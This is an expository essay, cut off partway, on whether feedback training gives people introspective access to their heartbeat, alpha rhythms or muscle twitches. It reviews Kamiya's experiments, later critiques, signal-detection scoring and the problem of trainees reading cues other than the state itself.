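# Can feedback training create introspective access? Studies of trained heartbeat, brain-rhythm and brain-pattern detection

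## How feedback training works and what introspection would require

Feedback training teaches people about processes in their own bodies that they do not normally notice. A device measures the process, and the trainee either watches the measurement or makes a judgement about it and learns whether the judgement was right. This is called biofeedback, or neurofeedback when the signal comes from the brain. In the earliest experiments, in the late 1950s, the psychologist Joe Kamiya asked volunteers to guess the state of their own brain waves. By the late 1960s, according to the book chapter *On the Nature of Alpha Feedback Training* (1978), investigators had used feedback to influence the electrical response of the skin, heart rate, blood pressure and brain activity, which had seemed beyond voluntary control. Clinicians have since tried feedback training as a treatment for epilepsy and attention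 deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Some trainees learn to name the state of their brain or heart without a display. They may have acquired introspection, the capacity to learn about one's own current mental state by a route that other people do not have. But they could also be using other cues. For example, a volunteer might be right about his brain waves because he has noticed how much time has passed since the last question. Which explanation fits a given experiment depends on how the training ran, how the researchers scored it, and how one defines introspection.

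### The training loop

*EEG-Neurofeedback as a Tool to Modulate Cognition and Behavior* (Enriquez-Geppert, Huster and Herrmann, 2017) divides a neurofeedback system into five elements. First, electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). Second, software removes contamination, which comes mostly from the eyes and muscles. Third, it extracts the feature of interest, such as the strength of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about 8 to 12 cycles a second that is strongest at the back of the head when a person is awake and relaxed with eyes closed. Fourth, it turns that feature into something the person can see or hear. In *Spontaneous Modulation of Alpha Power During a Neurofeedback Session Without Instructions*, for example, a grey circle on a screen changed size from moment to moment with the strength of the participant's alpha. The fifth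 element is the learner, who tries things and watches what happens to the circle.

The cleaning step matters because blinks and muscle tension produce electrical activity across the whole range of EEG frequencies. Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues warn that if the software doesn't correct for eye movements, participants may learn to move their eyes instead of changing their brain activity, and their scores would still rise.

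People may also change during a session because sitting quietly relaxes them or because an impressive machine raises their hopes. Researchers therefore compare real feedback with sham or yoked feedback, which does not depend on the trainee's own signal. In *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect for Participants*, the pitch of a tone followed alpha power on some trials. On others, participants heard a replay of a tone sequence from their first session or a tone that never changed. Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues replay a matched participant's feedback and let the comparison person's blinks interrupt it, so that the sham seems to respond. They caution that if the feedback sums up longer periods, such as thirty seconds, a replay may still be partly related to the comparison person's brain activity, since both people start out following the same instructions.

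To teach judgement, the computer waits until the signal is high or low, sounds a prompt, takes the trainee's answer and immediately reports whether it was right. The trainee sees no moving display. Kamiya's volunteers trained this way, answering "A" or "B".

The delay in feedback also depends on the sensor. EEG tracks brain activity to within milliseconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which responds more slowly, so a trainee in a scanner gets feedback on a brain state that has already passed. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical response that begins about a second after the neural activity, peaks at around six seconds and takes about eleven seconds to return to baseline.

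Finally, researchers test participants without feedback, which they call a test of transfer. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults*, the plan for a psychiatric study, has participants spend two and a half minutes in front of a still display, once before and once after the feedback runs. The second of these runs shows what they can do without the machine's help.

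### Detecting a state and controlling it

Feedback can train two abilities. Control, or self-regulation, is the ability to change the measured state in a required direction, such as making the circle larger or the heart slower. Detection, or discrimination, is the ability to tell which state one is in. A person might speed up her heart by picturing a quarrel and still be unable to say, a few minutes later, whether it is beating fast. Only detection is an obvious candidate for introspection, but Frederick (2012) pointed out in *Psychophysics of EEG Alpha State Discrimination* that nearly all neurofeedback research since the 1960s has trained control.

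Awareness theory, which *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* (Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans, 2020) traces to the biofeedback research of the 1970s, holds that people must become aware of a bodily response before they can control it. On this view, the display helps by drawing the trainee's attention to faint sensations that go with the response, much as sight and touch can help a deaf person learn to speak. If the theory were right, the difference between control and detection would matter less, because anyone who learned control would have learned detection on the way, and better detectors would be better controllers. But Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans note that control does not always go with the ability to detect. In *Generalization of skills between operant control and discrimination of EEG alpha*, Frederick, Heim and colleagues (2016) trained people on each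 skill and found that training in control carried over to detection, but training in detection did not carry over to control. This is close to the opposite of what awareness theory would lead one to expect. Few studies bear on the matter, and Sitaram and colleagues, who also treat the two as separate skills, say that too little work tests how they combine.

Control can also spoil a test of detection. A trainee who has learned to raise his alpha by relaxing could do so and then answer "high". He would be right, but he would have made the state before he named it. Frederick, Heim and Dunn (2019), in *Self-prompted discrimination and operant control of EEG alpha*, addressed this possibility by letting participants choose when to answer. Participants scored higher than the percentage of time their alpha spent in the correct state. Someone who pushed his alpha up or down and answered at random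 moments would have scored no better than that percentage, so the participants must have chosen their moments with some success. This result doesn't show what they based those choices on.

### Scoring detection

Detection tasks usually offer two answers, so a trainee who guesses will be right about half the time. Suppose she gets 60 right out of 100. If she guessed every answer, the binomial probability of getting 60 or more right would be about 0.03. Psychologists conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as significant, so her score is narrowly significant. A two-sided test, which also counts scores of 40 or lower, gives about 0.06. If a study has 20 trainees who all guess, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them will reach 60.

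The calculation also assumes that each trial is independent of the one before and that the two states come up equally often. If alpha is high on 70 trials out of 100, a trainee who always answers "high" gets 70 right without detecting anything.

Signal detection theory, a set of methods from the psychology of perception, deals with this by keeping two rates apart. The hit rate is the proportion of high-alpha trials on which the trainee says "high". The false-alarm rate is the proportion of low-alpha trials on which she says the same. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

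d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.7) is about 0.52, because 70 per cent of the curve lies below a point 0.52 standard deviations above its middle. A hit rate of 0.7 with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 therefore gives 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05.

The formula allows for a trainee's bias toward one answer. If the same trainee becomes more inclined to say "high" but her sensitivity doesn't change, her hit rate might rise to 0.9 and her false-alarm rate to 0.59. With equal numbers of high and low trials, her percentage correct drops from 70 to about 65, but her d′ is still 1.05. The trainee who always says "high" has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so he has no sensitivity. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that d′ is independent of bias if the internal signal follows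 bell curves of equal width for the two states. An unbiased trainee who gets 60 out of 100 trials right has a d′ of only about 0.5.

A good score rules out luck, but it doesn't show where the trainee's information came from. Someone guessing on 1,000 two-choice trials would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting at least 600 right. A trainee could reach that score by noticing that long waits tend to come before "high" trials.

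### Three measures of awareness

Whether a trainee is aware of the state she detects is a further question. Researchers have three ways of approaching it.

The simplest method is to ask participants. Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans describe people who moved a cursor with their brain activity and said they thought of lifting weights to send it down and of relaxing to send it up. Several added that after more practice they no longer needed the imagery. But experimenters usually collect such reports at the end, when participants may have forgotten things or may not think a faint feeling worth mentioning. People also differ in how much experience they require before they report any, so a cautious person and a bold one could describe the same experience differently. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of response criterion in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*. Questionnaires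 about one's own insight have a more serious problem, which Katyal and Fleming (2024) point out in *The future of metacognition research*. Answering them accurately requires the very insight they are meant to measure, so someone who has a bad memory and doesn't realize it may rate his memory as good.

Forced choice avoids the problem of reticence because the trainee has to pick an answer even when she thinks she has nothing to go on. In a nineteenth-century experiment that Jimenez and colleagues recount, Peirce and Jastrow tested themselves on which of two slightly different pressures on a finger was stronger. Even when they rated their preference at zero, they chose correctly well above half the time. One explanation is that they perceived the difference without being aware of it. Another, which Charles Eriksen raised in 1960 against many such findings, is that a rating of zero may reflect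 only a strict standard for saying that one felt something. Blindsight makes the first explanation hard to dismiss in general, because people with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing objects in the blind part of their visual field yet can point out or classify them better than chance. Forced choice therefore measures information that a person may have without experiencing it.

The remaining measure combines the two by having people rate their confidence after each answer. Suppose two trainees each get 70 trials right out of 100. One is confident on 45 of her 70 right answers and 13 of her 30 wrong ones. The other is confident on half of his right answers and half of his wrong ones. Both detect the state equally well, but only the first has some sense of when she is right. Fleming and Lau call this sense metacognitive sensitivity and distinguish it from a general tendency to give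 high confidence ratings. They also note that task performance limits it, since a trainee who performs at chance is right only by luck and so cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

In 2020 Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans were still recommending confidence measures as something neurofeedback researchers had yet to try. Katyal and Fleming describe a weakness of these measures in perception experiments. If some trials are harder than others, people can base their confidence on the difficulty itself. The same could happen in feedback training. A trainee who judges by the length of the wait will be confident after a very long wait, and usually right. Her confidence would match her accuracy even though all she knew about her alpha came from the time elapsed.

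### What introspection requires

According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *Introspection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010, revised 2024), few philosophers would call a process introspective unless it produces judgements about one's own current or very recent mental states, and not about anyone else's. Many, he adds, also require the process to be fairly direct, to detect a state that already existed, and to involve a special act of reflection.

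Training experiments meet some of these conditions more easily than others. A heartbeat is an event in the body, so a person who judges that her heart has just beaten is not, strictly, making a judgement about her mind. Schwitzgebel distinguishes the judgement that one's arms are crossed, which is about the body, from the judgement that it feels as though they are crossed, which is about the mind. Heartbeat detection can likewise be split into a claim about the heart and a claim about a thump felt in the chest. Only the claim about the thump meets, as it stands, the condition that introspection be about one's own mind. The skill as a whole meets it only if interoception (the sensing of the body's internal state) counts as a way of knowing one's own mind. Detecting brain signals raises much the same problem. Alpha is a voltage on the scalp, so a trainee who detects it is introspecting only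 if she does so through an accompanying state of mind, such as a drifting, unfocused calm.

The first-person condition excludes learning about oneself in the way that one learns about others. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is reading a printout of one's own brain activity, and the display in feedback training works like a moving printout. A trainee who watches it well has learned to read an instrument. Someone who detects his heartbeat with two fingers on his wrist is also using a method that would work just as well on his neighbour. A trainee who relaxes first and answers afterwards has trouble meeting the detection condition, since he created the state that he reports.

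Directness causes the most difficulty, and Schwitzgebel concedes that it is hard to say exactly what it involves. In his example, someone who sees a car twenty feet away and infers that they must be having a visual experience has not reached that conclusion directly. Participants in a feedback experiment could reach many correct answers in a similarly indirect way.

### Cue-reading

Cue-reading is judging a state correctly from something else that goes with it. Some cues lie in the task. A state that has just been high tends to stay high for a while, so the previous answer is a hint about the next one, and so is the time since the last prompt. *Interactions Between Discrimination and Control of EEG Alpha* found that the interval between trials carried some information about the right answer, though participants made little use of it. Other cues come through the external senses, such as the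 pulse pressing against a tight strap or a chair back, or the feel of one's own eyes moving. The rest are beliefs and inferences. Someone who knows that a resting heart beats about seventy times a minute, and who can judge half a minute, will report thirty-five beats without feeling any.

Every sense works through some intermediate signal. People see a cup by means of light, and someone who feels her heart beat feels some movement or pressure that the contraction causes. Several philosophers think of introspection in a similar way. On what Schwitzgebel calls self-detection accounts, a mental state causes a separate judgement about it, and introspection is roughly on a par with sense perception. Jorge Morales uses signal detection theory to treat introspection as attending to experiences of varying strength, with stronger experiences normally giving more accurate judgements. If accounts like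 these are right, introspection itself needs a signal that goes with the state. Such a signal is a cue, so a trainee's use of a cue does not by itself show that she isn't introspecting.

How direct a judgement feels also doesn't show whether it is introspective. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that our sense of immediate access to our own beliefs and desires is an "illusion of expertise". A strong chess player sees that a move is good without noticing the reasoning that practice has compressed. After a thousand trials, a trainee could likewise answer without effort while still relying on the waiting times she once worked out laboriously.

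We still need to determine what kind of cue it was. Four questions are the most useful when reading a training study.

1. Which signal carried the information? Experimenters can answer this by taking candidates away. They can make the waiting times uninformative, loosen the strap, or check whether eye movements predict the answers, and then see how much of the skill remains.

2. Could an outsider have used it? In a well-known study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers who explained why they had picked a pair of stockings overlooked the influence of its position. Across such experiments, people's accounts of their own choices resembled the guesses of outside observers, and the two psychologists concluded that both groups were drawing on the same common theories. The equivalent test in feedback training is to give another person, or a computer program, the timing and the earlier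 answers and see whether it scores as well as the trainee. If it does, her score is no evidence of privileged access.

3. Does the skill survive without feedback? A skill that vanishes with the display was probably a skill at reading the display. One that survives has passed only a first test, because the waiting times and the strap may still be there when the feedback is gone.

4. Does the person experience the state, or only name it? A trainee could press "A" reliably and find nothing in her experience that differs between "A" and "B", as a person with blindsight can point to a light that he says he does not see. Only her reports and her confidence, set beside her choices, bear on this. Even a clear "only names it" would not settle whether she introspects, since philosophers commonly count beliefs and intentions among the things people can introspect, and it is far from obvious that having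 a belief feels like anything.

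## Kamiya's alpha experiments and the first doubts, 1958 to 1984

In the 1950s, Joe Kamiya was a young member of the psychology faculty at the University of Chicago. He learned to record the EEG in a sleep laboratory whose researchers had found that people woken during rapid eye movements usually reported dreaming. He noticed that when people were awake and resting with their eyes closed, the alpha rhythm came and went roughly five to thirty times a minute, in bursts that lasted from a few tenths of a second to fifteen seconds or more. He wondered whether anything in a person's experience changed along with the bursts, as he recalled in *The First Communications About Operant Conditioning of the EEG* (Kamiya, 2011).

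Kamiya couldn't simply ask people, because no one had ever reported such brief changes, and a running commentary would have obscured the EEG with electrical noise from the muscles of speech. He took his method from animal research that Howard Hunt was doing in the same department. An experimenter can teach an animal to respond only when a light is on by rewarding it only for responses made then. Kamiya thought the same training might work with a signal inside the body. If people could learn to tell alpha from its absence, he reasoned, something they could sense must differ between the two, and they might then be able to describe it.

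### The bell experiment

Kamiya began his experiments in 1958. The subject lay with his eyes closed while an electrode at the back of his head recorded the EEG. A filter removed everything outside 8 to 12 cycles a second so that the experimenter could see the alpha on a moving chart. About five times a minute, at irregular intervals, the experimenter sounded a bell. Half the bells, in random order, came during an alpha burst and half during a gap between bursts. At each bell the subject guessed from how he felt, saying "A" for alpha or "B" for no alpha ("yes" or "no" in the earliest account), and the experimenter told him at once whether he was right.

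In 1962 Kamiya told a meeting of the Western Psychological Association that six subjects had learned to answer almost perfectly within 50 to 500 trials, or 10 to 100 minutes of training at five bells a minute. According to an often-told story, the first subject, a man named Bach, got 65 per cent right on the second day, 85 per cent on the third, and 400 answers in a row on the fourth, then gave a wrong one on purpose to find out whether Kamiya was tricking him.

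The subjects might have been using some cue in the procedure. Kamiya himself thought the bell might sound slightly different on the two kinds of trial, so he dropped it and asked the subjects to call out their states whenever they noticed them, and they could still identify them. He also reported that preliminary analyses of heart activity, breathing, eye movement and muscle tension had found no bodily signal that could have revealed the answer.

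Despite these checks, the experimenter still judged the chart by eye, chose when to ring the bell and told the subject whether each answer was right. He had to ring before the state ended, so he seldom let a burst or a gap run beyond six or seven seconds. The timing of the bells therefore depended partly on the subject's brain, and the length of a wait could have hinted at the answer. The leading behaviourist B. F. Skinner watched a session in the early 1960s and suggested that a machine should identify the states. Kamiya's technicians were already building one, but it was not ready in time for the results he reported in 1962.

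Kamiya then asked the trained subjects to bring about the states that went with their answers, and they could produce alpha on command. Alpha control began as an extension of this detection work.

Other researchers learned of most of this work informally, through Kamiya's talks and visits to his laboratory. "I did not publish much of my work," he wrote in 2011. His 1962 abstract, a few paragraphs long, gave the range of trials and the near-perfect scores, but no individual results and no count of people who tried and failed. He described the work again in a magazine article in 1968 and a book chapter in 1969, but in 1978 *On the Nature of Alpha Feedback Training*, by the psychiatrist Martin Orne and his colleague Stuart Wilson, still called the detection report anecdotal. Details seem to have changed in the retelling. *Neurofeedback learning modifies the incidence rate of alpha spindles*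 (Ossadtchi, Shamaeva and colleagues, 2017) reports that 80 per cent of subjects learned to classify their state and produce it on a prompt, but the figure of eight out of ten in Kamiya's own retrospective comes from a separate experiment that tested only control.

### A new kind of evidence about experience

When Kamiya trained as a psychologist, many in the field considered reports of private experience useless to science because nobody else could check them. He wanted to bring them back, and dream research gave him an argument. Sleepers forget or confuse their dreams, and recordings of EEG and eye movements pick up only a little of what the brain is doing, so neither source is reliable alone. But if the two agree night after night, each makes the other more credible, and a researcher can reasonably infer that there was a dream. Kamiya made this argument with Johann Stoyva in 1968, comparing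 the dream to the electron, which physicists accept because many independent observations point to it, although no one has observed it directly.

The bell experiment suggested that the same kind of agreement was possible in waking life, and it added training. Each answer was an introspective report that the experimenter could mark right or wrong. Skinner had already written about how people learn to name events inside themselves, and Kamiya believed his visitor was seeing this happen.

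The bell experiment showed less clearly what the states were like. Five of the six subjects thought their answers had to do with what they were thinking about or with trying to picture scenes. The sixth could not say why he was so accurate. Kamiya concluded that people found it easier to detect a difference between such brief states than to describe it.

He added that some subjects seemed able to do the task only by deliberately switching, at a regular pace, between picturing something and relaxed inattention. A person who decides to picture a beach already knows, without training, that she is picturing it, so the feedback could have taught her only that picturing things earns a "correct" for "B". If most of the subjects worked this way, they learned a new name for a mental state they could already introspect. The sixth man's case is less clear. He may have had information about his brain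 that never reached his experience, like people who choose correctly between two pressures they say they can't tell apart, or he may just have lacked the words for what he experienced.

### The "alpha experience"

Later in 1958 Kamiya tried to train people to control their alpha without first teaching them to detect it. The trainees sat alone in a dark room with their eyes closed and tried to keep on a tone that sounded whenever their alpha rose above a threshold set for each person. Almost all of them lowered their alpha at first, because the effort suppressed it. One complained that Kamiya had invented a diabolical device that let people succeed only if they didn't try. After about four sessions, most could raise their alpha above its starting level.

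Kamiya recognised that some of the rise might have come from people growing used to the laboratory. He recruited ten new people and had them alternate between five minutes of trying to raise alpha and five minutes of trying to lower it. Eight of the ten could move it in the direction he asked. After twenty trials of each kind, alpha was present 53 per cent of the time on the "up" trials and 17 per cent on the "down" trials.

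These longer periods gave people more time to notice what they were doing, and their descriptions became fuller. They said they pictured things to lower alpha, and a few mentioned a slight tension around the eyes. Several said that to raise it they entered a state of alert calm and followed the tone passively. Other subjects reported none of this, and Kamiya suspected that reports differed partly because people had different habits of language and of attending to their bodies. He also noticed that alpha rose during the rests between trials, apparently because people liked the state and stayed in it.

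Barbara Brown, who had taken up the method at a veterans' hospital in California, gave 45 people an hour with coloured lights. Each colour came on with a different type of brain wave, and she asked them to find the feelings that went with it. Afterwards they sorted more than a hundred mood words by colour. Compared with 45 people who had never seen the lights, they more often put words such as "calm", "peaceful" and "dreamlike" with the alpha colour, and "angry" and "irritated" with the colour for beta, a faster and smaller wave. Brown used more than one colour for each type of wave, so the associations of blue or red are unlikely to explain the result. But her comparison group had no feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the brain waves from that of spending an hour trying to match feelings to coloured lights.

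Studies of meditation seemed to point the same way, since both yogis and Zen masters showed strong alpha while meditating. *Time*'s *Alpha Wave of the Future* reported that one alpha researcher called the experience "subtle and ineffable", and that Kamiya connected its pleasure with letting go of anxieties. By then a dozen brands of portable brain-wave trainer were on sale for $300 or less, and "alpha training institutes" were multiplying. Horo, Naitoh and Johnson, of a US Navy laboratory, wrote in *Intensity and Coherence Contours During Self-Regulated High Alpha Activity* (1971) that it was generally accepted that people can learn to raise their alpha above its resting level.

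Enthusiasts had treated several claims as one: that people can detect alpha, that they can learn to raise it, that high alpha feels calm, and that raising it therefore makes a person calm. Researchers in the 1970s tested these claims separately and found more support for some than for others.

### Light and looking

Orne's group in Philadelphia set out to repeat the control results and at first succeeded. Sixteen men, shown a green light for alpha and a red one for its absence, went from about two seconds of alpha a minute to about eight in their first session. But when the lights went off between trials, the men produced far more alpha resting in darkness than they did while trying to produce it. When the experimenters asked them to suppress alpha, they did so almost completely on the first trial, so they did not have to learn that skill.

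Hans Berger, who first recorded the human EEG, had seen in 1929 that light reduces alpha. Paskewitz and Orne (1973), in *Visual Effects on Alpha Feedback Training*, therefore trained nine students in total darkness. In six sessions about a week apart, the students kept their eyes open while a tone rose in pitch whenever they produced alpha. They were close to their maximum within the first few minutes, while they were still just playing with the tone. Their best trial in the first session exceeded their best minute of that free play by only 7.2 per cent, which was not significant, and they showed no improvement in the sixth session.

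The experimenters then left a dim light on and changed nothing else. Seven new subjects almost doubled their alpha over the same free-play benchmark. Eight of the original nine, who had learned nothing in six dark sessions, came back for one session in the light and improved by 55.7 per cent. Training did not raise subjects' alpha in any of these conditions above the level they had shown at the start, when they sat relaxed with their eyes closed.

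Paskewitz and Orne concluded that feedback helps people recover suppressed alpha. In a dimly lit room, vision causes most of the suppression, and trainees learn to stop attending to what they see. Paskewitz and Orne also criticised experiments like Kamiya's that alternate "up" and "down" trials. People learn to suppress alpha within a trial or two, so a wide gap between the two kinds of trial may come mostly from suppression in the "down" trials. This could explain the gap between 53 and 17 per cent.

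Kamiya disputed the claim that training could never raise alpha above its highest resting level. In 1976 he and James Hardt argued with the psychologist William Plotkin over the evidence. Orne and Wilson allowed that other recording methods or longer training might produce true increases, but they agreed with Plotkin that the burden of proof lay with those who claimed them. Some later experiments face the same difficulty. Ossadtchi and colleagues found that nine people who received real feedback increased their alpha over two days, while nine who watched a replay of someone else's did not, so the feedback clearly mattered. But the participants kept their eyes open and watched a screen turn redder, conditions in which the Philadelphia group would also have expected improvement.

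Alpha can fall even when no light reaches the eye. In an unpublished experiment that Orne and Wilson describe, nine people sat in total darkness and waited for either a barely visible light or a barely audible sound, which came about 45 seconds after a signal. When they were looking for the light, their alpha fell steeply, in some cases nearly to zero, well before there was anything to see. Listening for the sound made little difference. Thomas Mulholland, another pioneer of alpha feedback, had proposed that the muscular work of focusing the eyes suppressed alpha. Pollen and Trachtenberg tested this by using a drug to stop the eye from focusing and giving people lenses so that they could still see clearly. Visual work still suppressed alpha. Trying to see seems to matter more than any particular movement of the eye.

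This plausibly explains what Kamiya's subjects were detecting. They said that picturing scenes went with "no alpha", and picturing a scene is a kind of looking. A person who answers by noticing that she is trying to see something is attending to her own mental act, which is close to ordinary introspection. If she goes by a slight strain around the eyes, she is noticing a bodily sensation. The preliminary checks Kamiya reported don't distinguish between these possibilities.

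### Fear and expectation

If alpha went with calm, fear should reduce it. Orne and Paskewitz (1974), in *Aversive Situational Effects on Alpha Feedback Training*, set out to frighten people and then see whether feedback would help them recover. They first gave male students an ordinary feedback session and made sure they were comfortable. They then invited back the 22 who had shown enough alpha, this time for an experiment with painful but harmless electric shocks, and ten agreed.

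At the second session the experimenters attached two conspicuous shock electrodes to each man's leg and turned out the lights. After four ordinary five-minute feedback trials, they told him that a third tone would sometimes sound along with the "no alpha" tone, that he could be shocked only while it was on, and that producing alpha would turn it off. Five more trials followed, each with one or two shocks, and the men repeated the whole session on another day.

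The men were frightened, as they said afterwards. Their hearts sped up by more than ten beats a minute when they heard the instructions, and the electrical responses of their skin became much more frequent. But their alpha barely changed. Before the threat, when they were expecting a shock session, their resting alpha was present 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.1 per cent on the first day. During the first shock trial, alpha was lower in the dangerous half-minutes than in the safe ones, but that difference had gone by the third trial.

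So people can be afraid and still produce plenty of alpha. The experiment gives weaker evidence about why. It had no comparison group without feedback, and the men had chosen to come back for shocks. Orne and Paskewitz couldn't rule out that fifty minutes of earlier feedback had taught the men to hold their alpha steady under threat, though they thought it unlikely. Earlier researchers had seen alpha fall with anxiety. Orne and Paskewitz suspected that those researchers had used situations that were new to their subjects and gave them something to look at, either of which would have lowered alpha.

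The pleasant feelings were also less common than the first reports suggested. *Subjective aspects of alpha enhancement* (Travis, Kondo and Knott, 1975) collected the experiences of 140 people from four studies. Orne and Wilson report that only about 60 per cent found trying to raise alpha pleasant or neutral. Orne's group had recruited people for an experiment on conditioning, without promising a special state, and very few described experiences like those of Kamiya's subjects. Those who did report calm felt it during the feedback trials. If alpha itself had produced the calm, they should have felt it most strongly while resting in the dark, when they had much more alpha.

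In 1974 Walsh found that people's expectations, and the hints they picked up about what the experimenter hoped for, strongly affected whether they reported a good experience. Plotkin, who ran alpha training of his own, reached a similar view in 1978. He attributed trainees' unusual experiences partly to the sensory deprivation of lying in a dark, quiet room and partly to suggestion and the feeling of succeeding at the task. Expectation, suggestion and the feeling of success are all forms of cue-reading. A trainee who believes that alpha is blissful and hears the tone that means alpha has good reason to report bliss, whatever his brain is doing.

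The same mental task also affected alpha differently in different people. Orne's group asked people in the dark to count backwards by ones, and alpha increased in seven of them and decreased in four. On a much harder subtraction task, people still tended to change in the same direction as before, and the pattern held on another day. If the same mental work raises alpha in one person and lowers it in another, no one can say what alpha feels like in general. This is less of a problem for detection, because a trainee needs only to find some feeling that goes with her own alpha, and feedback on her answers is a reasonable way to find it.

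### Repeating the detection result

Now that it was in doubt whether alpha brought calm and whether people could control it, Orne and Wilson thought Kamiya's original claim had become more important. If people could tell when they were producing alpha, then it corresponded to something they experienced, even if that wasn't calm.

In 1975 Orne's group automated the bell experiment. A tone sounded at intervals, the subject pressed one of two buttons, and a higher tone followed if the answer was correct. Subjects appeared to improve in a simple day-by-day analysis, mostly because they said "alpha" more and more often. This made them right more often when alpha was present and wrong more often when it was absent. Their sensitivity (d′) was very low. They had apparently come to believe that their alpha was increasing from day to day.

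They were right about that, and it damaged the experiment. Alpha rose so much by the second and third sessions that the equipment had trouble finding gaps of even one to three seconds, and the waits before the two kinds of trial became unequal. Legewie and colleagues also reported failures that year, as did Pavloski, Cott and Black. When these teams controlled the proportions of the two kinds of trial and other cues that might reveal the answer, their subjects couldn't tell alpha from its absence.

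Orne and Wilson did not dismiss Kamiya's findings on this evidence, because only a few people had taken part and the automated procedure might have hidden a real ability. They suggested that subjects might need longer stretches of each state than one to three seconds. Kamiya's subjects may also have had an easier task, because his experimenter could pick out clear bursts and gaps on the chart. Still, three failures under tighter control are what one would expect if his near-perfect scores had depended on something in his procedure.

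A more encouraging result came from Japan. 古満 and 柿木 (1984), in *α波の弁別と制御におよぼすバイオフィードバック訓練の効果* (on the effects of biofeedback training on discriminating and controlling alpha waves), divided 26 people into two groups, matched in pairs for how much alpha they produced. Both groups spent three five-minute sessions trying to increase their alpha, one with visual or auditory feedback from their own brains and the other with yoked feedback. Before and after the sessions, everyone judged sixty times whether alpha was present or absent. Only the group with real feedback became significantly more accurate, and it also increased its alpha.

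This experiment improves on Kamiya's by including a yoked group. Both groups had much the same practice at the test, time in the laboratory and hope of success, so none of these easily explains why only one group improved. Unlike the bell experiment, it trained people to control alpha and tested detection only before and after the training. The result suggests that learning to raise alpha helps people recognise it, as Frederick and colleagues found in 2016. It also fits awareness theory, which researchers were then testing on muscles and the heart.

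There are two reasons for caution. First, the trained group had more alpha by the end. If that carried over into the final test and they answered "present" more often, their accuracy could have risen without any gain in sensitivity, as it seemed to in Orne's experiment. Second, people given false feedback may learn wrong associations as they try to make sense of a signal unrelated to their own brains, which would lower their scores and make the trained group look better by comparison.

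By 1984 few of the claims made for alpha training in the late 1960s were secure. Alpha was not a measure of calm, the pleasant experience owed much to expectation and surroundings, and no one had convincingly shown that feedback raises alpha above a person's highest resting level. The claim that people can learn to detect alpha had been neither refuted nor properly replicated. Three attempts to replicate it had failed, one of them with flaws that its own experimenters pointed out, and the Japanese result came from a different method. Settling the question would require automating Kamiya's procedure, running many trials, and checking how much people could infer from the timing and the earlier answers. Frederick and his colleagues took this up in the 2010s.

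## Training people to detect muscle twitches and heartbeats, 1963 to 1990

While Kamiya was training people to recognise alpha, other psychologists tried feedback on muscles and the heart. Nobody could say in advance what alpha should feel like, but a twitch or a heartbeat happens at a definite moment and moves tissue that contains sensory nerves. That makes it easier to say what a trainee would be detecting if the training worked, and to find out what other cues she might be using.

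### A twitch that the subject heard as a tone

Hefferline and Perera (1963), in *Proprioceptive Discrimination of a Covert Operant without Its Observation by the Subject*, studied a twitch of the left thumb too small for the subject or the experimenter to see. It appeared only as a wave of less than 25 microvolts on an oscilloscope connected to the muscle. They wanted the subject to press a key with his right index finger within two seconds of each twitch, without noticing the twitch.

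They first recorded a session without any training. The subject's thumb twitched about 600 times an hour, or once every six seconds, and a forearm muscle that people use to press a key tensed faintly about as often. If the two events had been unrelated and randomly timed, the forearm would have tensed within two seconds of a twitch a little over a quarter of the time, and training had to raise that proportion.

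In the second session, the experimenter watched the oscilloscope and sounded a half-second tone as soon as he saw a twitch. The subject only had to press the key whenever he heard the tone, and he earned two cents for each point he scored this way. For the next four sessions, the experimenter waited two seconds after each twitch before sounding the tone, unless the forearm muscle tensed sooner, in which case he sounded it early. The muscle soon tensed much more often after twitches and much less often at other times, although neither twitches nor tensing became more common overall.

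In the seventh session, the experimenter gradually turned the tone down over twenty presentations until it was silent. The subject complained that it was getting hard to hear, and the experimenter told him to keep responding to the tones he did hear. He kept pressing the key after his twitches, and his results were almost the same as on the days with the tone. When the experimenters questioned him at the end, he said that he "still heard it".

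Only three people reached this stage. Five others, who had less training, showed the faint tensing but never pressed the key in response to a twitch. Accuracy dropped about halfway through the silent session for the one subject whose records Hefferline and Perera published, but not for the other two.

The experimenters concluded that faint sensations from the thumb had become the signal to press. They did not test this by numbing the thumb, so a single command in the nervous system may instead have come to produce both the twitch and the press. In either case, the man's presses followed an event in his own body while he believed he was answering a sound in the room.

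His instructions may have encouraged that belief. He was supposed to press only when he heard the tone, and pressing earned him money, so he had a motive to say he heard it. But when the experimenters brought the tone back for two more sessions, he pressed before they could sound it and said he sometimes heard it twice in quick succession. He had no obvious reason to invent that. In the last two sessions they withdrew both the tone and the pay. His forearm still tensed after many of his twitches, but he pressed the key no more than four or five times an hour, and he said he had actually heard the tone each time.

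He had therefore learned from feedback to respond to a bodily event without learning that it was one. This was not introspection, because introspection requires a judgement about one's own state and his only judgement was about a tone.

Hefferline and Perera compared their subject with an epileptic patient whom the neurologist Janice Stevens had trained a year earlier. Stevens played the patient the sound of his own abnormal brain activity and had him press a key when he heard it. He kept pressing after she removed the sound, and he reported that for the first time he sometimes felt a warning before an attack. This looks more like new access to his own condition, but his longer bursts of abnormal activity came with eye opening and rhythmic blinking, and Hefferline and Perera suspected that he was noticing the start of those movements.

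### Changes in heart rate

In *Operant discrimination of an interoceptive stimulus in rhesus monkeys*, Slucki, Adam and Porter (1965) operated on five monkeys so that the experimenters could press on the inner wall of a loop of small intestine. They gave the monkeys sugar pills for pressing a lever while the stimulation lasted. Because the experimenters chose when to apply the stimulation, they knew that the monkeys had not caused it. Experimenters can't control a person's heartbeat in this way, because the heart beats all the time and the person can speed it up or slow it down herself.

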